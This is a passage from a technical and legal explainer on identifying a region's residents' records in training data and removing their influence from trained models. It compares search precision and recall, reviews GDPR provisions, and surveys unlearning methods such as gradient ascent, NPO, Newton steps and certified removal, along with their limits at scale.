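Their own system has two features that would suit this task. It guesses place of birth and current location separately, and it lists the posts behind each guess, typically about 3 percent of a real user's history. A reviewer could read those posts to see whether "back home in Nanaimo" meant a current home or a childhood one.

### What an imperfect search finds and misses

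If the company combines several of these proxies into one search, it can set the search to flag a record only on strong evidence of residence or on any hint of it. The table shows one setting of each kind for the worked example, in which 2 million records concern residents and 98 million do not.

| | Strict search | Broad search |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 95% |
| Share of other records wrongly flagged | 1% | 10% |
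| Resident records found | 1.6 million | 1.9 million |
| Resident records missed | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| Other records removed | 980,000 | 9.8 million |
| Precision | 62% | 16% |

An error rate of 1 percent sounds small, but there are 49 other records for every resident record. In general,

precision = (r × s) / (r × s + w × (1 − s))

where s is the share of all records that concern residents, r is recall, and w is the share of other records that the search wrongly flags. The smaller the population, the lower the precision. If only 200,000 of the 100 million records concerned residents, the strict search would still find 80 percent of them, but its precision would fall from 62 to about 14 percent.

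The broad search finds 300,000 more resident records than the strict one, but it also removes 8.8 million more records that the order does not cover, or about 29 for each extra resident record. Whether that is worth it depends partly on the order. A company that must delete everything has reason to choose the broad search, while an order that asks for "best efforts" may let the company argue that losing a tenth of the training data is disproportionate. Missed records and wrongly removed ones also affect unlearning itself.

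The company can often do better by searching in two stages. It runs the broad search first, then applies a slower test, such as having a language model read the whole page, only to the 11.7 million records that the broad search flagged. If the slower test keeps 90 percent of the resident records and wrongly keeps 5 percent of the others, the company ends up with 1.71 million resident records and 490,000 others. Recall is then 85.5 percent and precision is 78 percent, both better than with the strict search. The gain depends on the second test using different evidence. If both stages look for the word "Vancouver", the second will repeat most of the first one's mistakes, including flagging records about Vancouver in Washington state.

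### Estimating what the search missed

The company does not know its recall, because it does not know how many residents' records there are. It can estimate the number it missed by having people check a random sample of the records it plans to keep.

If the reviewers check a sample of 3,000 retained records and find none that concerns a resident, some resident records could still remain, because a small sample can miss rare records by chance. If a share p of the retained records concerned residents, the chance of finding none in 3,000 would be (1 − p)^3000. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.1 percent, so the company can say with 95 percent confidence that at most about 0.1 percent of the retained records concern residents. The company retains 97.4 million records after the strict search, so this upper limit is about 97,000 records. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule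 of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3/n when a sample of n records contains no resident records. To lower the limit to 10,000 records, the company would need to find none in a sample of about 29,000.

After the strict search, a sample of 3,000 remaining records would very likely include some that the search missed. The 400,000 missed records are about 0.4 percent of what remains, so the company should find about 12 in the sample. It would then estimate that it had missed about 390,000 records, with a plausible range of 200,000 to 680,000. If a similar check of the flagged records shows that 1.6 million of them concern residents, that range implies a recall between 70 and 89 percent.

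The calculation assumes that reviewers can tell whether a record concerns a resident, but the records don't state residency. A reviewer who sees an untagged portrait on a page that names no place can only write "no sign of residency", which the calculation counts as "not a resident". If reviewers recognise only half of the resident records they see, finding none in a sample of 3,000 gives an upper limit of about 195,000 remaining resident records instead of 97,000. In practice they may recognise far fewer than half, because the search has already removed the records with obvious clues, so a company could find no residents in its sample and still hold hundreds of thousands of their pictures.

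The overlap between two searches can be used to estimate how many resident records exist, much as ecologists estimate fish populations. Suppose a search of geotags finds 900,000 resident records, a search of text finds 800,000, and 360,000 turn up in both. If the searches were independent, the total would be about 900,000 × 800,000 / 360,000, or 2 million. But a record with no geotag often has no useful text either, so both searches tend to miss the same records, and the estimate is too low.

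A better check uses people whose residence the company knows from another source, such as billing addresses or a survey. The company can gather their records, run the search and count how many of those records the search finds. If it finds 800 of 1,000, recall is about 80 percent, give or take 2.5 points. The margin is wider if the 1,000 records come from only 50 people, because the search tends to find or miss one person's records together. For the same reason, Jiang and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling photographers instead of individual pictures.

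The known residents also have to resemble the unknown ones. In the Reddit study, Hemmatian and colleagues could test their model only on users who had stated where they live. Its accuracy fell when they hid the place names, and the size of that drop suggests how much worse the model would do on people who had not stated where they live. A company that measured recall only on residents who openly mention their home town would similarly overestimate its recall for the rest.

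### Records that other people created

An account search finds what residents posted themselves, but misses a team photograph that a coach in Seattle uploaded, a reply that quotes a resident's deleted post, or a Toronto newspaper's report on a resident's trial. A resident may appear in all of these even if she has no account anywhere.

Replies are the easiest to trace if the platform stores which post each one answers. The company can follow the links from a resident's account to everything written in response, though it must decide whether a reply such as "congratulations!" counts as data about her. Scraped text may have lost those links. Finding residents in group photographs requires either a tag naming the people in them or a face search. News reports are easier to search because they usually contain a name and often a town, but many people share a name, and some reports omit the town.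 For example, one report on a prize may identify the winner as "Jennifer Lee of Burnaby" while another leaves out Burnaby.

Even after the company finds such a record, it may not have to delete it. Article 17 of the GDPR makes an exception where processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information, so there may be a stronger case for keeping a news report than a stranger's holiday album. If an order covers "data of residents" without mentioning other people's posts, the company has to guess whether those posts are included. It would do well to ask the regulator before deciding which kinds of record to search, because its recall figure means little until they agree on which records count.

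### Whether EU data can be separated

The dispute over AI training in Europe is largely about these records. In its complaints about Meta, noyb (2024) argued that the company could not properly tell the data of people in the EU and EEA from everyone else's. It cited an earlier case about data transfers to the United States, where it says Meta repeatedly described its processing as one global system that could not be "separated". The passages noyb cites come from confidential documents and do not appear in the published complaint.

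Meta warned in public notices that it might still use information about people who had objected or had no account, for instance if they "appear anywhere in an image shared on our Products or services". In its complaint against X, noyb raised the same problem of people's information appearing in other people's posts.

Meta and X have nevertheless made commitments they can keep only if they can sort accounts by region. Before its planned launch in 2024, Meta told the Irish regulator which posts by EU-based users it would include and said it would leave out accounts belonging to under-18s. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Meta would train on public posts and comments by adult users in the EU. X's undertaking to the Irish High Court covered posts by users in the EU and EEA.

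In its complaint against Meta, noyb made the same point. It objected to a form that made people select their country, arguing that Meta already assigned every account to a jurisdiction and so knew whether European law applied. This is compatible with the claim that the data cannot be separated, because identifying European accounts is different from identifying every European in the data. Meta can probably list the accounts it treats as European, with some errors from VPNs and house moves, but it cannot easily list every post in which a European appears.

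How much that matters depends on how many such posts there are, and neither noyb nor the companies give a figure. Removing the European accounts would achieve most of an order's purpose if these posts made up 1 percent of Europeans' data, but not if they made up 30 percent. A regulator could ask a company to measure the share on a sample of known residents before accepting either side's account. It should also compare the company's account with what the company has told other authorities about separating its data.

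### Whether the search is itself an intrusion

To find 2 million residents' records, the company has to examine all 100 million. It may guess the home region of many people who live elsewhere and never complained. It may also create a new list of probable residents, which someone could steal or misuse. Khan and colleagues report their accuracy as an "attack success rate" because they regard this kind of guessing as a threat to privacy. Anyone who wants access to the Reddit collection must agree not to re-identify its users.

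European law partly supports the objection. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company whose purposes do not require it to identify people need not keep or acquire extra information just to comply with the regulation. If the company can show that it cannot identify a person, several individual rights, including erasure, do not apply unless that person supplies information that lets the company identify them.

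According to CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), guidance from the French regulator, this will often be the case with training data. An AI developer does not in principle need to know who is in its dataset. If data protection requires it to blur the faces in a set of photographs, it does not have to keep the originals in case someone later asks for deletion. It also does not have to record the web address of every page it scraped, though the guidance expects it to document its sources adequately.

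However, Article 11 does not forbid a search. It removes a duty to gather more information, and a company may still use the geotags, log-ins and page titles it already has. The French guidance is also written for requests from individuals, whereas a regulator who orders a population removed has presumably already weighed some of the intrusion. Clearview would find it especially hard to argue that its purposes do not require identifying people, because its clients use it to identify people. Article 11 also does not bind a Canadian regulator.

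The objection is strongest against methods that create new information about everyone, such as running a language model over each person's full post history. It is weak against filtering on a field the company already has, and weaker still if the company already estimates users' locations to sell advertising. A sensible search would start with recorded fields and use inference only on records that those fields leave in doubt. It would store a yes or no for each record instead of a guessed address. The company still has to keep the list while it carries out and tests the removal, so it should restrict access to the list and agree a date for deleting it.

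### Asking people to come forward

A company can avoid much of the guessing if residents identify themselves. CNIL says people may supply extra information, such as an image or a username, to help a company find their data. For a text collection too large to search by keyword, it suggests that the developer ask for the addresses of the relevant web pages and keep an index of the pages it scraped. The company may demand proof only if it reasonably doubts that the data belong to the person asking.

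Precision should then be high, though confirming that the data are hers does not confirm that she lives in the province. A utility bill would help confirm her residence, but it would also give the company her home address. A photograph can also uncover records that an account search misses, including group pictures posted by strangers. A face-search company can run this search immediately because it already has vectors for its whole database. A company that only trained an image generator would first have to compute a vector for every face in its training set, which brings back the intrusion it was trying to avoid.

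Relying on residents to come forward has the weakness of low recall. If 5 percent of the territory's residents respond, each with an average number of records, and the company finds all of their records, it removes 100,000 of the 2 million. The strict search finds 1.6 million, and matching it would require 80 percent of residents to respond. Many people in a scraped dataset have never heard of the company that holds it, and some are children or have died.

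The form itself can lower the numbers further. To object to Meta's use of their posts in 2024, people had to log in, choose a country, type an email address the company already had and give reasons, according to noyb. The reasons seem to have made little difference, since Meta took only 50 seconds to approve a test objection that said "no reasons given". A separate form for data from outside Meta's platforms asked for a screenshot of an AI output containing the person's data, so people couldn't use it if their scraped records had influenced the model but never appeared in an output.

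A company under a population order therefore needs to search as well as invite requests. The people who come forward could help it measure how well the search works, since their residence is known and the company can count how many of their records it had already found. Under the French guidance, though, it may use the information they supply only for exercising their rights. Testing a search that covers everyone else probably goes beyond that, so the company should ask them for separate permission on the same form. It should also expect the recall figure to be too high if the people who respond are those most visible online.

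## Methods for removing the records' influence from the weights

Suppose the company in the worked example correctly identifies all 2 million resident records. It trained its model without preparing for removals. It could retrain from scratch on the other 98 million records, but adjusting the existing weights would take much less computation. One pass through the forget set and an equal number of retained records covers 4 million records, or 4 percent of a single pass through the full training data.

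Some methods adjust the weights in many small steps to make the model fit the forget set (the records to be removed) less closely. Others estimate the weights that retraining without those records would have produced and update the model to match in a single step.

### Gradient ascent

The *gradient* gives, for each weight, how fast the error on a batch of records would rise if that weight increased. Ordinary training moves the weights against the gradient. Gradient ascent moves them along it for records in the forget set, so the model gets worse at those records. Many versions balance this with ordinary training on the retain set:

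θ_new = θ + η × ( ∇L(F) − λ × ∇L(R) )

- θ is the list of current weights, and θ_new is the list after one step.
- L(F) is the model's average error, or loss, on a batch from the forget set, and ∇L(F) is its gradient. Adding this gradient raises the error.
- L(R) is the same average for a batch from the retain set. Subtracting its gradient lowers the error there, which repairs some of the damage.
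- η sets the size of the step, and λ sets how much the repair counts. With λ = 0, the formula is gradient ascent alone.

Gradient ascent raises the model's loss on the deleted records, and it is difficult to know when to stop. A language model's loss has no upper limit, so the ascent can continue indefinitely, but a model retrained without those records would still have low loss on many of them. If a resident posted "Happy birthday, Mum!", the retrained model would still assign that sentence a high probability because thousands of other people wrote it too. Gradient ascent keeps lowering the sentence's probability and eventually pushes it below the retrained model's.

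In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), gradient ascent brought accuracy on the forgotten questions close to zero, both with and without training on the retain set. But the models' answers became much worse, largely because the models repeated single tokens (words or parts of words).

Milder unlearning also does damage, mostly to material that resembles the forget set. *Hierarchical Federated Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a run on TOFU, a benchmark that trains a model on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors and then removes some of the authors. Between the first and fifth passes, the model's score fell from 92 to 55 percent on the forgotten authors, from 90 to 66 percent on the authors it should have kept, and only from 82 to 80 percent on general facts. If an order covered one province, the similar material would include posts by people in the next province.

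### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adds a brake to gradient ascent. It adapts a way of training chatbots on pairs of better and worse answers, but uses only the worse ones, which here are the records in the forget set. It lowers this loss:

L_NPO = (2/β) × average over F of log( 1 + (p / p₀)^β )

Here p is the probability the current model gives to a record's text, and p₀ is the probability the original model gave it, so the company has to keep a frozen copy of the original model. The number β controls how soon the brake takes effect.

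Each NPO step is a gradient ascent step in which every record has its own weighting:

weighting = 2 × (p / p₀)^β / ( 1 + (p / p₀)^β )

At the start, p equals p₀, so the weighting is 1 and NPO behaves exactly like gradient ascent. With β = 0.1, the weighting is about 0.67 once a passage has become a thousand times less likely, and 0.02 once it has become 10²⁰ times less likely. A 10²⁰-fold drop is less extreme than it looks, because a passage's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its words. A variant called SimNPO drops the frozen copy and adjusts for the length of the text.

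The brake makes collapse less likely, but it does not steer the model toward the retrained reference. Its strength depends only on how far a record's probability has fallen since the original model. It therefore acts equally on a birthday greeting and a resident's street address whose probabilities have fallen by the same amount, although retraining would barely change the greeting's probability and might make the address very unlikely.

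*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) compares these methods on Qwen3.5-27B, a language model with 27 billion weights, using 236 forget examples and five passes. It scores forgetting and the knowledge the model should keep, where 1 is best. Adding retain-set training to gradient ascent changed almost nothing. Adding it to NPO raised the score for kept knowledge from 0.870 to 0.924 but lowered the forgetting score from 0.893 to 0.716.

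When the forget examples also included supporting facts from which the model could work out the target fact, the forgetting score recovered to 0.883, but the score for kept knowledge fell to 0.891. Under a population order, some of those supporting facts would come from other people's records, which are outside the forget set. A model retrained without the residents' records could still make such inferences, so a high forgetting score does not necessarily mean that the model is close to the retrained reference.

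### The Newton step

The Newton step tries to calculate the retrained weights directly. For n training records, of which m are in the forget set, the formula is

θ_new = θ + (1 / (n − m)) × H⁻¹ × (sum of ∇ℓ(z) over the records z in F)

- ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on one record. In a fully trained model, the gradients of all the records add up to zero, because they pull the weights in directions that cancel out. The sum over F is the part of that balance that disappears when the records go.
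- H, the *Hessian*, is a table of second derivatives. It gives the rate at which each weight's gradient changes as every other weight changes, averaged over the retain set. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the missing pull into a distance.

In the earlier example of five commuting times, the model is their average, 40 minutes, which minimises the squared error (θ − time)². For the commuter who takes 100 minutes, the gradient is 2 × (40 − 100) = −120, and the second derivative is 2. The step gives 40 + (1/4) × (1/2) × (−120) = 25, exactly the average of the other four. The result is exact because the second derivative of a squared error is the same for every θ. For most other losses it changes with θ, so one step gives only a close approximation of the retrained weights.

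The size of the Hessian makes the Newton step difficult for a large model. A model with 1 billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, which would fill 2 exabytes at two bytes each. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) show in *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* that leaving the Hessian out avoids this problem and turns the Newton step into gradient ascent. They warn that the model may then "over-forget", because the formula doesn't account for how sensitive the retained records are to each weight. Their method adds a correction based on those records.

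Updating only some of the weights can also make a model less accurate. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier method of this kind that lowered the accuracy of a simple handwritten-digit classifier by more than 10 percent when it removed 0.5 percent of the training data.

| Method | Forget set | Retain set | Second derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent alone | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
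| Gradient ascent with repair | Needed | A sample | Not needed |
| NPO | Needed, plus a frozen copy of the model | Optional sample | Not needed |
| Newton step | Needed | Needed, unless the company saved the Hessian | Needed |

### Certified removal

Even a tiny error remaining after the Newton step can reveal that a record was in the training data. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a model in which one weight depends on a single record. If the training data never included that record, the weight is exactly zero. If removal leaves the weight at, say, 0.001, anyone who can read the weights knows the record was there.

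*Certified removal* uses random noise to hide the error that remains after the company takes the Newton step. The company calculates an upper bound on that error and checks that the noise is large enough to cover it. If it is, the removal provably meets the (ε, δ) guarantee described earlier.

Guo and colleagues add the noise during training, as a random term in the loss. This sets a fixed limit on the total error that removals can introduce. Each removal adds to a bound on that error, and when the bound exceeds the limit, the company has to retrain. Unusual records add more to the bound. In a test on handwritten digits, oddly shaped 3s and 8s added the most.

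Their largest test used 1 million photographs of scenes. A network trained on separate, public data turned each photograph into a list of numbers, and the researchers applied training and unlearning only to a simple linear classifier that used those numbers. Preparing the classifier for removals reduced its accuracy from 88.6 to 83.3 percent. It could then support more than 10,000 removals before it needed retraining, and each removal took less than 1/250 of the computation needed to retrain.

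A company that trained its model in the ordinary way cannot use this version, because it never added the random term. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, instead add the noise after the Newton step. Their method also works without the retain set if the company has saved the Hessian. They prove that the distance between the result of the step and the true retrained weights is at most

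K × (m / n)²

where K depends on the shape of the loss. Removing 2 million records instead of one multiplies this bound by 4 trillion, and the noise has to grow in proportion.

### How many records the proofs allow

Sekhari and colleagues define a method's *deletion capacity* as the largest number of records it can remove while keeping the model's expected loss on new data within 0.01 of the best possible. For a model with d weights, they prove that their method can remove at least

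c × n × √ε / (d × log(1/δ))^¼

records, where c is a constant that depends on the loss. Take c = 1 purely for illustration, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. For 100 million training records and a model with 1 billion weights, the formula gives about 305,000 records, far fewer than the territory's 2 million. With 1 trillion weights, it gives about 54,000.

Collecting more data does not help with a population order. The formula allows deletion of a fixed share of the training data, about 0.3 percent in the first case, and the territory's residents account for 2 percent however large the dataset becomes. If a company relied only on differential privacy, a way of training that limits each record's influence from the start, its deletion capacity would shrink with the square root of d, to about 900 records in the same example. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and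 Canonne, 2023) closed the gap between the upper and lower bounds for that approach.

The 305,000 figure comes from one proof's guarantee, which later work has improved. Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* that gradient descent on the retain set, followed by noise, has a capacity proportional to n × √α, where α is the extra error the company will accept. The capacity no longer depends on the number of weights. With α = 0.01, it is a tenth of the data, up to a constant factor, so 2 percent could well be within it.

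That result applies to forget records that resemble the retained ones. If they differ greatly, removing even one can take longer than retraining, because the starting weights may be arbitrarily far from the right weights for the retained records. The records of a province's residents are not a random sample of the training data, especially if the residents write in a language that few other people use. Allouah and colleagues offer a remedy that reduces the influence of extreme gradients during the original training, so a company cannot apply it to a model that is already trained.

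Sekhari and colleagues show that for some problems, no method can remove more than a certain fraction of the data without harming performance on new data, even if the company still has all the rest. For example, if a model estimates how often a coin lands heads and someone deletes only the heads, retraining on the remaining flips gives the wrong answer. Similarly, a perfectly retrained model may do worse on a province after losing the data of everyone who lives there, and a regulator should not count that decline as a failure of unlearning.

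### Why the proofs do not cover large networks

Most of these proofs assume that the loss is *convex*, which means roughly that it is shaped like a bowl, with no separate valleys. The stronger versions assume a single lowest point, so that retraining would end there and the Newton step moves the weights towards it. A neural network's loss has many low points, since swapping two of the network's internal units, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the network's behaviour. The Newton step also requires the gradients of all the training records to add up to zero. In a large language model they usually do not, because companies tend to stop training well before the loss reaches any minimum.

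The Newton step can also move in the wrong direction where the loss curves downwards, and it can't be computed where the loss is flat, because the Hessian has no inverse there. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the usual fix, which adds a constant to the Hessian's diagonal so that the step is calculated as if the loss curved upwards in every direction. If the constant is very large, it outweighs the Hessian, and the step becomes a small gradient step.

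Recent papers acknowledge that the guarantees of certified unlearning may not extend to modern deep networks. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) suggests that its proofs could extend to some non-convex losses but leaves open whether transformers, the networks behind most language models, meet the conditions. *SoK* (2026), a survey, notes that many certified methods for deep networks need smooth losses or well-behaved Hessians, which modern networks may not have. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) introduces a Newton-type method, but its working example is still regression with linear models.

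One method avoids these assumptions. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, first shrink the weights to a maximum overall length, then train on the retain set with noise:

θ_new = θ − η × ( clip(∇L(R)) + λ × θ ) + noise

The clip function shortens any gradient that is longer than a set limit. The optional λ term shrinks every weight by about half or more at each step in the version of the proof that includes it. After enough steps, the noise hides whether the starting model had ever been trained on the forget set. The method does not use the forget records, and the formula for the noise does not depend on how many there are, so in principle removing 2 million records takes no more noise than removing one.

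Large models are a problem for this method because it adds separate noise to every weight, and the total noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. With the other settings unchanged, a model with 1 billion weights would receive about 220 times as much total noise as one with 20,000. Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that scaling to very large models may be difficult. Their main tests used networks with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights and removed a random 10 percent of the data.

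On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the larger network reached 40 percent accuracy after 10 passes through the data with unlearning, compared with 18 passes with retraining. Reaching 50 percent took 23 passes instead of 30. In one run, the noisy steps first reduced accuracy almost to zero, and ordinary training then restored it. In a test with a larger network, the researchers froze the main part, which had learned from public data, and applied unlearning only to three layers on top. On a harder set with 100 classes, this saved 2 passes out of 34.

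### When only the model and the forget set remain

Some companies no longer have the retained data or never had it, for instance because they downloaded the model from another developer. They can still run gradient ascent or NPO without the repair term. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that no method using only the model and the forget set can always match retraining.

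An unlearning method that receives only the trained model and the records to remove cannot always reproduce the result of retraining. For example, a lending model's only weight might be the lowest income of anyone in the training data who repaid a loan. In one dataset, the people who repaid earn 20,000, 22,000 and 60,000 dollars. In another, they earn 20,000, 55,000 and 60,000. Both datasets produce a threshold of 20,000. If the person earning 20,000 asks for removal, retraining would raise the threshold to 22,000 in the first case and to 55,000 in the second. The unlearning method receives the same model and the same record in both cases, so it cannot be used to determine which threshold is right.

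The general proof uses several datasets that produce the same model but have very different retrained references after the same records are removed. The method must spread its output over all of those references, so it cannot give the right one a high probability. With N such datasets, ε must be at least roughly log N. For the hard-margin support vector machine, a standard classifier, no finite ε works for every dataset if the method must leave the model useful, even when only one record is removed.

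A model can avoid this problem by storing more about its data. Radić and colleagues show that for a threshold model like the lending example, the information stored must grow at least in proportion to the number of deletions it has to support. Ordinary training keeps only the one boundary point.

The result depends on how the model learns, so it doesn't prove that forget-only unlearning must fail on a particular language model. To rely on this method, though, a company would need evidence that the weights contain enough about the *retained* records to work out what retraining would have produced. Large models memorise some of their data, but memorising the forgotten records doesn't help with that. The theorem doesn't apply if the company keeps the retain set or the Hessian, so a company that receives an order should not delete its retained data before it has finished the removal.

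The order of training also matters. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, studied models that learned the same datasets in different orders. For a type of linear model, they proved that the distance between two such models grows exponentially with the number of gradient ascent steps on the forget set, so they cannot both end up near a single retrained reference. Even if each model is compared with its own reference, retrained in that model's order, at least one must be far from its reference after enough steps, because the two references stay a fixed distance apart.

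They also trained Llama and Qwen language models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, on the same four datasets in four different orders. They then unlearned one dataset of refusals to answer unsafe requests. On the 8-billion-weight Llama model, gradient ascent reduced the average log probability of a refusal by 14.9 when that dataset came first in training and by 2.9 when it came last. With NPO, the reductions were 2.2 and 0.7. Across the models, the loss of accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 20 percent between orders.

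A company that trained on residents' posts in a recent update may therefore need many more steps to remove them than one that used them early. It should check its training logs before choosing how many steps to run. The study leaves out methods that also train on retained data, and those might narrow the differences.

### A test on face identities

Most language-model tests remove facts or passages, but a population order requires removing everything about a person. Face models allow a test closer to this. *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) connects a network that predicts something about a face, such as an age group, to a separate memory. The memory holds one entry per person, which combines the features of that person's training pictures. To forget someone, the method deletes their entry and then briefly retrains the network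 with one new photograph of them and the retained data.

This method ran up to 54.8 times faster than retraining, not counting the time needed to build the memory. It needs only one photograph per person, which would suit a company that no longer has the original pictures. However, deleting a person's entry from the memory doesn't remove what the network's own weights have learned, and Fan and colleagues don't formally guarantee that all of the person's information is gone.

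The method also does not fit the company's situation, because the memory must be built before the order arrives. This requires storing a face profile for every person in the training data, and Fan and colleagues treat those profiles as privacy-sensitive. A regulator in a case like Clearview's would probably want the profiles deleted too.

### How damage grows with the size of the forget set

An order to remove one population's data covers many more records than the usual test of a removal method, though the share of the training data it covers is less unusual.

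| Test | Records removed | Share of the data used |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU, largest standard setting | 400 | 10% of the fine-tuning data |
| Koloskova and colleagues, small networks | 5,000 to 6,000 | 10% |
| Guo and colleagues, scene photographs | More than 10,000 | 1% |
| Worked example | 2 million | 2% |

The shares in the first two rows are high because the datasets are small. TOFU's 400 questions are a tenth of the model's fine-tuning data, but a tiny amount compared with its pretraining data. The two largest removals in the table were from small networks and a linear classifier, so they are weak evidence about language models.

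At the sizes researchers have tested, larger forget sets usually do more damage. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) finds that the TOFU benchmark gets steadily harder as the forget set grows from 1 to 5 to 10 percent. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), an 8-billion-weight model began to lose more of its general usefulness as the forget set grew from 50 to 100.

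*ZeroUnlearn* (2026) tests its own method on the widest range of forget-set sizes, from 10 to 1,000 facts. As the sets grew, the score for preserving other facts fell from 20.6 to 12.2. More than half of that drop had occurred by 50 facts, although scores for small sets varied a lot between runs. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 13.1 to 14.3. Forgetting also got worse. The measure of how much the model still knew of the facts it was meant to forget, which should be near zero, rose from 0.4 with 50 facts to 6.7 with 1,000.

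*Models in the dark*, a survey by Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), warns that performance may deteriorate exponentially as a company removes more data, which researchers call catastrophic unlearning. The *ZeroUnlearn* figures don't show that, since perplexity rose by only about 9 percent as the forget set grew a hundredfold. But 2 million records is 2,000 times the size of its largest forget set, and the figures don't show whether the rise would stay slow at that scale.

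In one experiment in *RapidUn* (2025), by contrast, unlearning improved as the number of forget examples rose from 10 to 80, with 120 retained examples throughout. The aim, which Triantafillou and colleagues would call unlearning, was to remove a model's response to planted triggers. The forget examples were samples of that behaviour, so having more of them made it clearer what to remove. When an order covers a population's data and the list of records is complete, an extra record only adds to what must be removed.

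Many of those records may have left hardly any trace. *Confess What You Know* (2026) measured how gradient ascent damages retained data when a forget set mixes memorised records with ones the model has never seen. The never-seen records caused most of the damage, presumably because the model predicts such text from general knowledge, and making the text less likely damages that knowledge. Records that the model saw but barely memorised may well have the same effect.

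The company could limit the damage to the model's performance by applying gradient ascent only to records that the model has memorised. The other records may each have only a slight effect, but 2 million of them can together make the model fluent in a local dialect, for example, and a reference model retrained without them might lack that fluency. Leaving them out of the gradient ascent would therefore leave some of the influence that the order is meant to remove.

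Before changing the real model, the company could train a small model on 1 percent of its data, remove the influence of the roughly 20,000 resident records in that sample, and compare the result with a small model retrained without them. Repeating this with larger samples would show how the damage from removal grows.

It is uncertain how well such a trial predicts the result for a larger model. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) finds that larger models memorise more before unlearning, but that afterwards they have forgotten roughly as much as smaller ones and perform better on retained data. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tested models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights and concludes that larger ones are harder to unlearn, though they keep their general abilities. Both results suggest that a small trial would not badly underestimate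 the damage to the rest of the larger model, but they disagree on whether it would overestimate how much that model forgets.

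## When the list of records is incomplete or wrong

The strict search described earlier finds 1.6 million of the 2 million resident records and wrongly flags 980,000 records about other people. If the company uses the flagged records as its forget set, the 400,000 resident records that the search missed stay in the training data, and the model loses records that the order doesn't cover.

### Corrective unlearning

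The closest research on missed records concerns tampering. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, consider a developer who discovers after training that someone has tampered with the data, but who can identify only some of the affected records. *Corrective unlearning* means removing the effect of all the affected records while knowing only some of them. The main variable is

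γ = affected records identified / all affected records

For a population order, γ is the recall of the search, so the strict search gives γ = 0.8.

Retraining is no longer a reliable standard when γ is below 1, because a model retrained on the retain set avoids residents' records only if the list is complete. With γ = 0.8, the company's supposed retain set of 97.4 million records still includes 400,000 residents' records that the order covers, or about one in 240. Retraining and the repair step in gradient ascent both train the model on those records again. An unlearned model could therefore match the company's retrained model perfectly and still carry their influence.

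How much the missed records matter depends on what the model learned from them. If a resident's street address appears in only one record and the search finds it, retraining removes the address even if the search misses other residents' records. But the local dialect appears in most of the records, and the model may learn it almost as well from 400,000 of them as from 2 million.

A person with several records may be only partly removed. If every resident had ten records and the search had an independent 80 percent chance of finding each one, it would find all ten for only 11 percent of residents. In practice, a search tends to find or miss a person's records together, so it would remove more people completely, and miss more completely, than in this example.

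### How complete the list has to be

Goel and colleagues tested several methods on image classifiers after tampering with the training pictures in two ways. In one test, they whitened a few pixels in the corner of 500 pictures, 1 percent of the training data, and gave all 500 the same label. The trained model then gave that label to other pictures with the white patch. In the other test, they swapped the labels on half the pictures in each of two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. They then gave each method between 10 and 100 percent of the tampered pictures.

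Retraining without the identified pictures did not weaken the patch's effect while γ was below 0.8. At γ = 0.8, only 100 patched pictures remain among almost 50,000, or 0.2 percent. The missed residents' records are a larger share, 0.4 percent, of what the company keeps. However, attackers design such patches to be learned from few examples, unlike most residents' posts. A company would probably see something closer to the result with swapped labels, where retraining improved the model steadily as γ rose.

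One method, selective synaptic dampening, removed the patch at γ = 0.1. It shrinks the weights that matter disproportionately to the identified records compared with the rest. It doesn't train on the retained data, so it doesn't learn the patch again. But it lowered accuracy on other pictures by about 9 percentage points on one dataset and 3 on another, and it did not correct the swapped labels at all. Goel and colleagues found that the patch depended heavily on a few weights, while the effect of the swapped labels was spread over many. Fluency in a dialect is presumably spread over many weights too, so this method may fail to remove the kind of influence that missed records restore.

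Two assumptions in these tests don't hold for a population order. First, Goel and colleagues assume that the identified records are a random sample of the affected ones, as they would be if a developer inspected a random part of the data. A search for geotags and place names instead finds the residents who leave such clues. Second, the tests assume that the affected records are wrong because someone tampered with them, so removing their influence should improve the model in a way the developer can measure. Residents' records are mostly correct, and removing them usually makes the model slightly worse.

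The company could try to use the records it has found to find the rest. Goel and colleagues note that whether this works depends on how many records the developer has identified, how complex the data are and how hard the affected records are to detect. The company has 1.6 million resident records, far more than Goel and colleagues had. But a classifier trained on those records would tend to learn the clues that the search used, and so miss the same people. Many of its training examples would also be wrong, because 38 percent of the flagged records concern someone else.

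*Task arithmetic* could work from a sample of the population's data instead of a full list of records. It trains a copy of the model further on the sample, then subtracts the resulting change in the weights from the original model. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) applies this method when the developer can't access the training data but has a separate sample with the same kind of corruption. A company could try this with posts from volunteers who live in the territory. The subtraction might weaken the model's ability to use the local dialect, including what it learned from residents the search missed. It could not target a missed resident's address, because the volunteers' posts don't contain it.

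### Unlearning without the forget set

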